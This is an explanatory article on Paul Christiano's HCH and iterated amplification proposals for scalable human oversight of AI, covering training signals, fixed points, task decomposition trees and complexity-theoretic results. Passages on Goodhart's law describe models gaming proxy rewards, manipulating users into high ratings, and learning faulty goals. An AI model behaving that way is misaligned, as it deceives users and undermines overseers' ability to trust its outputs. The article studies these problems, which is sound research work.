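# HCH and Iterated Amplification: Recursive Human Oversight of AI

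## Why human supervision runs out, and where these proposals came from

HCH and iterated amplification are two connected proposals in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Paul Christiano developed both, first as a doctoral student at UC Berkeley and then as a researcher at OpenAI. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imagined process in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who have the same help. Iterated amplification is a method for training a real AI model to behave roughly like that process. Both proposals are motivated by the fact that people train AI systems by showing them good work or by grading their work, and can't do either once a task is hard enough.

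### Where a training signal comes from

A machine-learning model starts out behaving more or less at random and improves by small adjustments. To choose each adjustment, the training program needs a training signal, which is either a correct answer to compare with the model's attempt or a number that rates the attempt. The formal theory usually takes this signal for granted, as OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) points out, but in practice someone or something has to provide it.

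The easiest source of feedback to obtain is an automatic score. A program can work out who won a game of Go or check that a list of numbers is in order. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics and coding comes from such scores. A checker compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code, and the model earns a reward if it passes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that these rewards are less noisy than human opinion. However, they can be rare, so the model may have little to learn from for long periods, and they usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

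When a task has no checker, people can do it themselves and have the model copy them, which is called imitation learning. For example, a person labels thousands of images or steers a robot by remote control, and the model learns to predict what the person would do. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses code repair to illustrate how copying and checking fall short in different ways. A model that learns from human repairs writes small, human-looking patches that do not reliably work, while a model that learns only from a correctness check gets the code to work without regard for how a person would have written it.

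People can also rate what the model produces. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things out and shifts toward whatever earned a higher reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and those predictions serve as the main model's reward. Developers now often hand part of the rating to another AI model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes one common form, the rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria that a language model grades one by one and combines into a single score. Rubrics extend training to open-ended work, but the results depend on how good the grader is, and somebody still has to know what a good answer looks like.

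### Comparing two transit systems

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe some tasks as "beyond human scale": a single person can't perform them, or take in enough of the situation to judge how well an AI system performed them. Their examples include setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. They work through a third example in detail, comparing two designs for a city's public transit system.

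A simulation could score a transit design automatically by counting passengers or averaging waiting times, but no program can decide how to weigh a shorter commute against years of construction in somebody's street. Planners could record their verdicts on many pairs of designs and train a model to reproduce them, but human judgements here may be very far from the best possible, and the model would learn their faults too. Having people rate assessments of the designs doesn't help much either, because a person who cannot tell which design is better also cannot tell which assessment is better, and will tend to reward the one that reads well. Building the systems and seeing what happens gives a reliable answer, but it takes about ten years per example, which is far too slow to train anything.

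Christiano and colleagues also list what a proper comparison would involve. Someone has to forecast how many people will use each system, where bottlenecks will form and how often the system will break down. They also have to find comparable projects, work out why this one will cost more or less, and ask which groups of passengers each design serves badly. Finally, they have to decide how to trade immediate costs against distant ones, which depends partly on interest rates and partly on how patient the city is. A person could make headway on many of these pieces even though the whole comparison is too much, and iterated amplification relies on this. But putting the pieces together takes value judgements that no outside measurement supplies.

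### When the measure becomes the target

People who cannot measure what they want usually measure a proxy. The 2018 paper's example is user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and may well correlate with long-term benefit to society, which is very hard to measure. But a model strongly optimised to maximise reported satisfaction may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

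A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), puts the problem in symbols. Let r\*(x, y) be the true value of output y in response to input x, which nobody observes, and let r̃(x, y) be the proxy reward that training actually uses. The proxy gap is the difference between them:

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

Early in training, the proxy reward correlates with real quality. Further optimisation pushes the model toward unusual outputs, where this correlation breaks down and the reward depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

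*Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked both the proxy reward and the true reward while training a model for legal reasoning, using a proxy that rewarded surface features of the answers. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy rose steadily from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward hovered around zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The model's legal reasoning did not improve, but it did not get worse either, which is milder than the cases that worry Christiano, where the real objective suffers. The experimenters could see the divergence because they had correct answers to check against, whereas with the transit designs they would have had only the rising proxy score.

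A model can learn to pursue the wrong thing from a bad training signal, but also from a perfect one. Suppose infallible planners graded every transit assessment during training, and the cheaper design happened to be the better one in all the training cities. A model that had learned to prefer the cheaper design would get full marks, as would one that had learned to weigh costs against benefits. Nobody could tell the two apart until they assessed a city where the expensive design was better. Researchers often call the problem outer misalignment when the signal is faulty, and inner misalignment when a model learns a faulty goal from a sound signal. Iterated amplification is mainly an attempt to supply a better signal, and making sure that the model learns the right goal from it is a further problem.

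### Scalable oversight

The wider problem is usually called scalable oversight. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, but its meaning has since changed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both definitions. In 2016 the problem was how to make good use of limited human oversight in training, and by 2022 it was how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

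A shortage of human time is easier to work around than a lack of human ability. In a profile by Kumar, *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (2016), Christiano says a careful evaluator could spend several hours on a decision that a machine made in one second. He proposes evaluating only the decisions that would teach the system most. For example, if a phone interrupts a call with a calendar alert and has never done anything similar, a human would review that decision. This selection does not help when the reviewer lacks the ability to judge a decision. Someone who has not mastered chess may criticise a computer's move and later find out that the computer was right, however carefully the moves they review are chosen. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the same two limits for current AI agents, which can act faster than a person can review them or work outside the reviewer's expertise.

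Several methods try to extend people's ability to supervise AI. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) groups iterated amplification with recursive reward modelling because both break a hard evaluation into simpler ones that people can supervise. In a third method, debate, AI systems argue opposing sides and a person judges the arguments. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), it is unclear whether any of these methods, including iterated amplification, would work on loosely defined research tasks that are hard to supervise.

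### Why not keep people in charge of every decision?

One alternative is to let AI systems advise and have a person make each decision. Christiano agreed that this can keep decisions in line with what the person wants. But in the grant summary that Kumar reproduces, he wrote that such control becomes "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI improves. Reviewing the decisions takes hours of people's time, and some decisions will be too hard for them to understand. In another of his examples, an AI system recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. The person in charge can approve the design without understanding it, but then they don't really control the decision. If they refuse instead, they permanently give up a large class of things the AI system could have done.

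Giving those things up would be tolerable if everyone did it, but Christiano doubts that everyone would. He therefore requires a safe method to be competitive, meaning that the systems it produces should be nearly as capable and nearly as cheap as the best unsafe systems anyone could build with the same technology. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which he endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes the goal as assistants of any level of power that can compete with unaligned AI and only try to help their operators. In 2017 he gave a quantitative criterion, counting a method as a success if the fraction of resources that goes to safety falls toward zero as AI systems become more powerful.

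As he remarked, safety alone is easy to get, because one can always build a spreadsheet instead. But if safe systems perform much worse, whoever accepts the most risk will field the most effective systems, and a less careful country may overtake one that holds back its own AI industry. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano added that the choice is hard to reverse, because once AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people have nothing comparable to go back to.

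This requirement is very strict, perhaps too strict. A somewhat more expensive method could still prevail if governments insisted on it, and ordinary training might prove safe enough in practice without meeting the requirement. Christiano accepts that society will pay something for safety, but he argues that every increase in the price makes agreement harder, and that it is very hard to predict how far behind an uncompetitive method will fall.

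Ajeya Cotra's 2018 summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes a trade-off that makes this requirement difficult to meet. Training a model to copy people closely, or rewarding each step a person finds reasonable, keeps it near known human behaviour and therefore near human ability. Rewarding eventual results lets it discover strategies no person has thought of, including ones that exploit the gap between the proxy and the real goal. Iterated amplification keeps the cautious kind of training and tries to gain the extra ability by improving what the model copies. Cotra thought it reasonable to expect the end product to need about as many resources to run as other AI systems, since it is just another trained model, but left open how many its training would need.

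### From indirect normativity to iterated amplification, 2012 to 2018

Christiano's early work started from a more philosophical question: how could anyone write down a goal for a very powerful AI without already knowing, in detail, what is good? The philosopher Nick Bostrom had given the name "indirect normativity" to one strategy, which is to describe how to find out what is good instead of describing the good itself. In April 2012, Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, offered a precise version. He did not think it solved the problem. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first exactly specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. A later essay of his, *Indirect decision theory*, has the idea in one line, as a function that assigns a value to each possible world w:

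U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

The AI would then choose actions that maximize the expected value of U. But the imagined judge has to evaluate entire futures, and it is not clear that a real AI system could work out what the judge would conclude.

In December 2014 he turned from judging outcomes to judging actions. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the one with the highest estimate. If the designers get the overseer slightly wrong, he argued, they will probably get a lacklustre assistant rather than one that works against them. But the agent does only what looks good to the overseer, so the overseer's ability caps the agent's. Later that month he suggested raising the cap by letting the overseer consult the agent while rating its actions.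 The overseer also rates what the agent does during that consultation, and may consult the agent again to do so, and so on without end.

HCH, which Christiano posted on 29 January 2016, turns this endless regress into a standalone definition. He called it the best way he had at the time to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, and admitted that it had plenty of problems. That year he also published ALBA, an explicit training scheme that builds a stronger overseer out of the current agent, trains the next agent under that overseer, and repeats. Cotra's summary presented the mature version in 2018. On 22 October 2018, OpenAI announced the first experiments, on five toy problems such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written program standing in for the human. A week later, Christiano (2018) began collecting his earlier essays into a sequence on the Alignment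 Forum, a website for alignment research.

HCH is the target, and iterated amplification is the way to approximate it. Nobody could run HCH, because it requires an endless supply of copies of one person, each with further copies to consult. But it defines the right output as whatever that person would say with all that help. Iterated amplification starts with one real person and a weak model, and trains the model to imitate the person working with several copies of itself. As the model improves, so does the team it imitates. If every round goes well, the result is a single fast model whose answers resemble those of an enormous team of copies of that person.

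## HCH: a person who can consult copies of themselves

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, a repost of his 2016 essay, Christiano (2018) imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. The name HCH is a recursive acronym whose last letter stands for HCH itself, an idea Christiano credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky.

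The circularity is easier to handle one level at a time. Write H(Q, M) for the answer Hugh gives to question Q when he can consult a machine M. Then:

HCH₀(Q) = H(Q, no machine)

HCHₙ(Q) = H(Q, HCHₙ₋₁)

HCH₀ is Hugh on his own. HCH₁ is Hugh with a machine that answers as HCH₀ would, and HCH₂ is Hugh with a machine that answers as HCH₁ would. HCH is the limit of this sequence, provided the answers converge.

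*Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano's forerunner to the HCH essay, uses chess as an example. In it, Hugh can recognise checkmate but can't plan ahead. To judge whether White can force a win from a given position, he tries each legal move and asks the machine whether White wins from the resulting position, with Black to play. Each extra level extends the search by one move. With enough levels, and some care about games that repeat positions, Hugh's answers become perfect, although no copy looks beyond the next move.

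### What each copy knows

All the copies are Hugh at the same moment of his life, with the same memories and skills. Each copy sees its own question and the answers its machine returns. It doesn't know the original question unless the copy above included it, and it doesn't remember any other question. Christiano describes his earlier version as "the same two days unfolding over and over again" with a different question each time.

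The working time can be set freely, so Rafael Harth, in a comment on Christiano's post, treats HCH as a family of schemes with two settings, the person and the time they have to think. Christiano's forerunner essay allows a few days, in which the person may write programs, consult a friend or run an experiment. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that studies how to break up thinking tasks, allows 15 minutes. In the ideal version, the clock stops while a copy waits for an answer. If waiting counted towards the limit, the whole tree would have to finish within the top person's 15 minutes, and there would be little point in having a tree.

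The tree is also useless if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, because every copy then does the same and nobody does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, suggested that Hugh answer what he can and split the rest into smaller questions. Hugh could attach a note about how far he has divided the problem, and a copy that gets stuck could report that it made no progress. But the copies don't share memory, so thousands of them might prove the same lemma in different branches.

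### More than one solution

When the tree has no bottom level, the definition becomes an equation. A machine J counts as HCH if, for every question Q,

J(Q) = H(Q, J)

In other words, if Hugh answers every question with J's help, his answers are the ones J already gives. Mathematicians call such a J a fixed point. *Implementing our considered judgment* uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that at least one exists, as long as J may randomize its answers. The theorem applies to any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself. Christiano limits questions and answers to files of one gigabyte, so there are finitely many, and a slight change in J's probabilities changes Hugh's only slightly.

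Without randomness, the equation may have no solution. Suppose Hugh gets a yes-or-no question, puts the same question to the machine and then gives the opposite answer. The answers from HCH₀, HCH₁, HCH₂ and every later level will alternate between yes and no. Only a machine that randomly says yes half the time solves the equation.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees a solution but not a unique one. If Hugh just passes a question on, any answer solves the equation. In chess, a loop of positions can count as won for White only because each leads to another that counts as won. Commenting on Christiano's post, cousin_it raised more worrying possibilities. HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer, or be irrationally convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof.

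Christiano had already described something similar, a virus-like answer V that leads every copy that reads it to reply with V. He thought a complete takeover unlikely, because Hugh can answer some questions directly and would have no reason to reply to those with V. He found a partial infection more plausible, particularly if the copies search through huge numbers of possibilities or their questions depend on one another in a circle. He hoped the copies could check their own reasoning in enough detail to catch such answers. If they couldn't, he would allow only well-founded questions, those whose chains of subquestions all end. When cousin_it raised the problem, Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition without this condition. He added that if a bad solution exists, someone has to do the work of ruling it out, and that he would not count on a method "magically finding the answer".

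A finite depth makes the solution unique. HCH₀ depends only on Hugh, HCH₁ depends only on Hugh and HCH₀, and so on up, so no answer can be supported only by itself. A budget that shrinks with every consultation has the same effect. A finite tree can still give terrible answers. A copy that looks through thousands of arguments may pick one that is persuasive and false, and the copies above may believe it. But in principle, someone could trace that mistake to where it started.

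### Versions that someone could build

Christiano also defined three variants in which something real takes the place of the perfect machine:

- HCHᴾ uses a prediction algorithm P. It is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- max-HCHᴬ uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm A. It is the output A produces when it tries to get the best possible rating from a human who has consulted max-HCHᴬ.
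- HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ uses a prediction market, where traders bet on what a human will say after consulting the market.

HCHᴾ is easy to confuse with P's prediction of HCH. To predict HCH, P would have to guess the output of an infinite tree that nobody has observed. HCHᴾ only requires P to predict one person using a machine that exists, and anyone can check the prediction by having a person use that machine. However, P's weaknesses affect what it has to predict. If P is bad at arithmetic, the person consulting HCHᴾ gets wrong sums and may rely on them, whereas the correct sums would be the target if P were predicting HCH. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general but to be easier to implement.

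*Implementing our considered judgment* describes a way to run something like HCHᴾ. The system keeps a log of questions and answers, and P predicts the next entry. For 99% of questions, the system returns P's prediction. For the other 1%, a real person works through the question, consulting P whenever they like, and adds their answer to the log. If P predicts perfectly, its answers match those of a person who has consulted P, as in the equation above.

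In Christiano's first version, the training questions were random files. Nearly all of these are gibberish, so P could be right about 99.999% of them and wrong about every meaningful question. The person might also behave strangely, since someone who flips 100,000 coins and finds that they spell out a sensible question about scientific method will suspect that something is wrong. To fix these problems, Christiano had P generate the training questions as well, by predicting which questions people ask the machine in the course of their work.

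None of the variants can be more capable than the predictor, learner or traders it is made from. Christiano didn't know whether they can be equally capable, but his intuition was that max-HCHᴬ probably can and the other two probably can't. He gave no reason, but a plausible one is that a reinforcement learner can come up with answers no person would have written, so long as the person recognises them as good. However, it can also find answers that only look good. Christiano did note that a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests. He left open whether a prudent person could keep the system both capable and true to their interests.

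### Weak and strong HCH

In the 2016 definition, each consultation consists of one question and one answer. People now call this weak HCH. In strong HCH, Hugh can have a continuing conversation with a copy, which remembers what they have discussed. Suppose he asks a copy which of two flats he should rent, and then wonders why it gave so little weight to the traffic noise. In strong HCH he can ask that same copy, while in weak HCH he has to ask a new one and include the details of both flats and the first copy's answer.

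In Ought's version of such a conversation, each message returns a reply and a reference to the copy in its new state. The old state remains available, so Hugh can go back to the moment before he mentioned the noise and ask about the rent instead. He can also pass the reference to another copy, which can then continue the conversation. Real people can't return to an earlier state, so Ought gives each message to a different worker, along with a written record of the conversation so far.

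*Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes strong HCH more loosely, as copies that can talk directly to each other and share an external memory. In one of its examples, a person who doesn't know calculus has to work out how to build a rocket, which looks hard for weak HCH. In strong HCH, knowledge could accumulate in the shared memory while the people act as workers, much like ants in a colony. Alex Zhu, who wrote the FAQ, admitted to still being somewhat confused about the details, and the ant comparison leaves it unclear whether any of the people would understand the rocket.

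According to Zhu, most people take plain "HCH" to mean the weak version, but Christiano had come to use it for the strong one. So two people can disagree about whether HCH could build the rocket simply because they have different versions in mind.

### What people use HCH for

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi distinguishes three purposes for which people use HCH. One is Christiano's original purpose of defining a person's enlightened judgement, meaning what that person would conclude after proper reflection. We can test such a definition by checking whether it fits people's intuitions in clear cases, and it may not always fit. For example, an altruistic Hugh who gets a trivial question might decide that the world needs a cancer cure more, and reply with the cure. Intuitively, this isn't an enlightened answer to the question, even if it is perhaps an enlightened thing to do.

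HCH can also serve as an intermediate alignment scheme, more concrete than a philosophical ideal but less concrete than a training method. Coherent extrapolated volition, by comparison, defines a person's true wishes as those they would have if they were fully informed, had weighed every option and understood their own biases. This describes good judgement directly but doesn't explain how to produce it. HCH gives engineers a structure to imitate, but someone has to argue that the judgement it produces is good. People who use HCH in this way mostly want to know how closely a real system can approximate it and what resources that would take.

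Theorists can treat HCH as a model of computation, like a Turing machine. They replace Hugh with a component they understand, such as any polynomial-time algorithm, and work out which problems a tree of those components could solve. Proofs are possible only because the human is left out, so they can show what the tree can compute but are no evidence that Hugh would use it wisely.

### Is it like one person thinking for a very long time?

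*Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes HCH as an attempt to capture what a person would think about a topic given unlimited time. One copy makes progress and passes its notes to another, so a long chain of copies can stand in for one person who keeps working. If the tree can imitate one such person, it can imitate a team, then a team of teams, and eventually all the mental work in an economy the size of the United States.

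House-hunting makes this sound reasonable. With unlimited time, a buyer could visit every neighbourhood in every city and check its safety, prices and walkability. With enough copies, the buyer could send one to check each feature of each neighbourhood, and have others combine the reports. Richard Kennaway, commenting on Christiano's post, criticised the tree for only giving the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, but faster, though that is a very good result if Hugh would have needed a million years.

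The FAQ also argues that enough time can make up for a lack of talent. It supposes that a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years. It then supposes that a person with an IQ of 160 needs 100 years to make the progress that the first person makes in one, and that the same ratio holds from 160 to 140 and from 140 to 120. A person with an IQ of 120 would therefore need:

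2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years

The arithmetic is right, but each factor of 100 assumes that the slower thinker eventually succeeds. If the proof needs an idea they could never grasp, extra time doesn't help. The calculation also describes one person who remembers two billion years of work, while the workers in HCH start each question with no memory of earlier ones.

An exchange in the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH* bears on how much that memory matters. cousin_it asked Christiano what a tree could do with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day of thinking each, which comes to 1,111,111,111 working days, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that it was roughly enough to "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if the copies can pass along references to material they haven't read. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were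 less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked what the people at each level would be doing all day.

This seems like a serious problem for the comparison. A person who had worked on physics for three million years would presumably understand relativity, but a copy with one day probably never would, and would have to work on a fragment by following other copies' notes. Still, the case for HCH would hold if a large team of non-experts could together do what an expert can, whether or not the tree resembles one long-lived thinker. Whether they can depends on how well hard problems split into pieces.

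### Would its judgement be worth having?

Christiano himself raised the objection, in *Implementing our considered judgment*, that more copies don't help if the person is too limited to use them. A four-year-old with access to their own considered judgement would have nothing sensible to say about political economy, and neither would Christiano if he had only a few seconds per question. He hoped that an adult with a few days has crossed some threshold, because they know to ask "How should I approach this question?" and have time to use the answer. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* reports that he places chimpanzees below the threshold and most humans, past a certain level of intelligence, above it.

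Chess is evidence for his view, since an adult with this kind of help would probably play perfectly and a four-year-old would still play terribly. But political economy has no test of success as clear as checkmate, so it is much harder to tell whether adults have crossed the threshold there. If there is no threshold, a wiser being might regard our considered judgement roughly as we regard the child's. Christiano thought this might be acceptable, since our considered judgement would at least probably be much wiser than our current judgement.

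Some questions need facts that thinking alone can't supply. For example, the tree can't work out exactly how much Mars weighs without the relevant measurements. Christiano didn't consider this much of a drawback, because the right answer to "What should I do?" may be to run an experiment.

A different worry is that a tree of good people may not be good as a whole. Critics compare the tree to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese by following written rules. If each copy of Hugh works on a small part of a design that none of them understands, no copy can notice that the finished product would be harmful, however decent Hugh is. The usual reply is that bad intentions come from particular pressures, such as a search for whatever answer will most impress the reader, so the task is to make the tree more capable without creating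 those pressures. This is a reasonable aim, but it means Hugh's good character isn't enough to make the tree safe.

If the tree does preserve Hugh's character, it is an agent with his aims rather than a neutral tool, and it will deceive people whenever Hugh, after as much thought, would consider deception right. His aims may also change as he reflects. A comment in the discussion of Wei Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* quotes Christiano as saying it is "up for debate" whether idealised reflection captures what a person actually prefers. Reflection could produce a selfish version of the person, with values opposed to the original's, and there may be no process of reflection that avoids this. In that case, Hugh would have good grounds for rejecting the tree's advice even if every copy reasoned without a mistake.

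## How a question moves through the tree, and what the tree can compute

Whether copies of one person can solve a hard problem together depends partly on how they pass work to one another. Ought's taxonomy starts with a single worker who has 15 minutes. In the next arrangement, workers take turns, each continuing from the previous worker's notes. Together they can do much more than a single worker, but the notes must be short enough to read and extend in 15 minutes. The arrangement becomes a tree when each worker can also give subquestions to other workers, who can do the same.

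### Multiplying 351 by 5019

Ought illustrates the tree with the question "What is 351 × 5019?" Each node is one copy working on one question. Its small workspace holds the question, the subquestions it has asked so far with their answers, and eventually its reply. The top node splits 351 into 300, 50 and 1. It asks for 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019 but works out 1 × 5019 itself, so its last subquestion asks for the sum of the two answers and 5019.

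| Node | Question it sees | Answers it receives from the nodes below | Its reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | What is 351 × 5019? | 1,505,700; 250,950; 1,761,669 | 1,761,669 |
| First helper | What is 300 × 5019? | None, unless it asks for help | 1,505,700 |
| Second helper | What is 50 × 5019? | None, unless it asks for help | 250,950 |
| Third helper | What is 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5019? | None, unless it asks for help | 1,761,669 |

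The first helper might ask for 3 × 5019 and add two zeros to the result. The third helper doesn't know that its numbers come from a multiplication, and nobody below the top of the tree sees the number 351.

The example assumes that answers arrive instantly, but real people take time to answer. If the clock stops while a worker waits, the worker gets extra time to think, which breaks the 15-minute limit. A second worker could take over when the answer arrives, but anything the first worker didn't write down would be lost. Or the first worker could write a simple program in advance to combine the answers, but then they couldn't change their approach after seeing them. Ought prefers to hand over to a second worker, as long as workers can leave notes.

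### Budgets, pointers and follow-up messages

Each node gets a budget, because otherwise it could keep asking subquestions forever. A node that asks a subquestion decides how much of its own budget the answer may use, and keeps whatever is left. For example, if the top node has 20 calls and lets the first helper use up to 8, but the helper uses only 3, the top node still has 17. In Christiano's version, the first node might start with a billion operations, and a node uses one each time it looks at a piece of data or sends a message to another node. A node that runs out must reply at once, although its reply can be a request for more resources. Ought would like a guarantee that if the system can reach a given quality of answer at all, it can do so with some finite budget.

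A bigger problem is that all the information has to fit into questions that someone can read in 15 minutes. Nobody could ask the tree to sort a million items, because the top node couldn't read the list in that time. Pointers solve this. A pointer is a label, such as #1, that stands for a piece of data without showing it. If the top node wants to multiply two numbers, it can put both behind pointers, so that its helper sees only "What is #1 × #2?" The helper can look at either number or pass the pointers on unopened. It could ask whether #1 equals 1 and, if so, return #2 without learning what number it is.

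Ought handles a book by chaining pointers, so that each message contains about a sentence and a pointer to the rest. Christiano and colleagues suggest something similar for training. A person splitting up a question about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document would look only at small parts of the document. Ideally, the subquestions depend on smaller and smaller parts until each concerns a single fact. This seems realistic for a document with fairly separate chapters, but less so for one where a remark on page 90 changes the meaning of page 3.

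Pointers can also stand for copies, which lets a node in strong HCH send a follow-up message to a copy it has already consulted. A message can contain pointers to several copies, so a node can ask one copy to have two others debate a question and report their arguments.

All these objects are immutable, meaning they can't change once they exist. A node that asks for a sorted version of a list gets a pointer to a new list, and the old list stays as it was. Earlier states of copies also remain available. Immutability keeps each node's job simple, because a node that affects the rest of the tree only through its reply just has to give the most helpful answer to whoever asked. If it could sort a shared list in place, it might ruin the work of a node in a distant branch that needed the original order. To avoid this, it would have to know how every other node uses the list, but it sees only its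 own question.

Ought also considers looser arrangements, such as workspaces that stay open after producing a reply. Asked how many cars there are in the US, workers could start with the answer "I don't know" and improve it step by step. Whenever an answer changed, the system would mark the workspaces that rely on it as out of date, so that someone would revisit them. This takes some pressure off each worker, whose reply would otherwise be final. However, an algorithm has to choose which workspace to work on next, because no worker sees more than one.

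Another addition, reflection, lets a node treat the tree itself as data. The node can ask for a pointer to all the questions and answers so far, then ask other nodes how the tree used its budget, or whether any part of it searched through more than a million options. But no node can read the whole tree, so examining it is another large problem that the nodes must split up. If they can't yet split up large problems well, reflection won't help them much.

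### Meta-execution: deciding how to decide

In an ordinary tree, a person reads a question and decides what to do next, but the tree doesn't show how they decide. In meta-execution, Christiano replaces each decision with its own tree. The system asks the new tree "What action should we take in context #1?", where #1 points to the workspace. The new tree works out an action, such as a subquestion to ask, and the system carries it out. Then the system asks again, with a pointer to the updated workspace.

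In the multiplication example, the first node of the new tree might ask what kind of question #1 contains, without seeing 351 × 5019 itself, and learn that it is a product of two whole numbers. It then asks how to approach such products, and another node suggests splitting the first number by its digits. Further nodes find the first digit and compose the subquestion "What is 300 × 5019?" All this work produces one action. The original top node took four actions (three subquestions and a reply), so it would take four of these trees to replace it.

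The pieces can be very small. In Ought's example, the context is a question made up of a first word and the words after it, and each word is made up of a first letter and a pointer to the rest. The new tree's reply may also contain many pointers, so the system turns it into text by asking for the first character, then for what remains. To identify a character, it asks for the character's numerical code, then whether that number is zero, whether it is even or odd, and so on. If the reply to a yes-or-no question is neither yes nor no, the system can ask again.

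This is a very roundabout way to multiply, and Liam Donovan asked on the forum LessWrong what the extra layer was for. He suggested that pointers mainly make HCH more capable, while the extra layer mainly makes it more secure. That seems mostly right. A tree with pointers can already compute anything a computer can, so another layer can't expand what it can compute, but it can protect people from inputs that would harm them if they saw them whole. The layer may also save work, because the system can store advice that doesn't depend on the details of a case, such as how to split a number by its digits, and reuse it for other products.

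### Which problems the tree could solve in theory

Ought argues that a tree with pointers can compute anything a computer can, because it can simulate a Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and fixed rules for what to do next. One node can carry out one step and pass the result on. Pointers link each cell to its neighbours, so no node has to look at more than a small part of the tape.

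This leaves open how much work a problem takes. Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the input length n. Polynomial growth stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³, while exponential growth is like 2ⁿ. For n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses these classes to compare ways of supervising AI. It replaces the human with a polynomial-time algorithm H and puts no limit on the AI's computing power. An AI that copies H can solve only the problems H can solve. If H judges the AI's answers, the AI can also solve problems whose solutions H could check but not find.

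A debate between two perfect players can solve even harder problems. One example is counting the primes below 2ⁿ, where H can test a single number but not all of them. One debater, Alice, states the total for the whole range and the total for its lower half, which implies a total for the upper half. If the overall total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and her opponent Bob says which. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, which H tests. For n = 100, this takes about 100 rounds.

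In 2020, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger extended the comparison to amplification and several other methods. He assumed that the human can solve every problem in polynomial time and nothing harder, that training and the resulting model can be arbitrarily powerful, and that the human can consult the model during training. A method "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in that class, the human has a strategy with the following property: any model that is optimal under the training objective, given that strategy, always answers the problem correctly. The human doesn't have to be able to check the answer, only to know that the model is optimal. For amplification, an optimal model M satisfies

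M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q

which is the equation that defines HCH.

| Class | Problems it contains | A method that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Those solvable in polynomial time | Imitating an unaided human |
| NP | Those where a "yes" has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time | Having a human judge answers |
| PSPACE | Those solvable with polynomial memory, however long it takes | Debate |
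| EXP | Those solvable in exponential time | Amplification without pointers (weak HCH) |
| NEXP | Those where a "yes" has a proof that can be checked in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Those that some program always answers correctly after finitely many steps | Amplification with pointers (as in strong HCH) |

Each class contains all the classes above it. Hubinger's results are lower bounds, so a method may be more powerful than its place in the table suggests.

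### Why weak HCH reaches EXP

Hubinger first showed only that weak HCH reaches PSPACE. In that proof, each question contains a Turing machine's state and its entire tape. H carries out one step and asks the model to continue from there. Because the whole tape has to fit in a question, the proof covers only machines that use polynomial memory. Pointers remove that limit, so the same proof then covers every machine that eventually halts, which shows that HCH with pointers reaches R.

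But a question doesn't have to contain the tape. A commenter sketched a proof that weak HCH reaches EXP, and Hubinger, who was already working on one, published the correction with help from Sam Eisenstat. A slightly simplified version runs as follows. Suppose the machine finishes within T steps. Let C(i, j) be the symbol in cell j after i steps, along with the machine's state if its head is on that cell. In one step, the machine can change only the cell under its head and move the head by at most one cell. So to work out C(i, j), H needs only

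C(i − 1, j − 1), C(i − 1, j) and C(i − 1, j + 1)

and asks the model for all three. Each of these leads to three questions about the step before, until the questions reach step 0, when the tape contains just the input. If the machine returns to cell 0 at the end and stays there, C(T, 0) gives its final answer.

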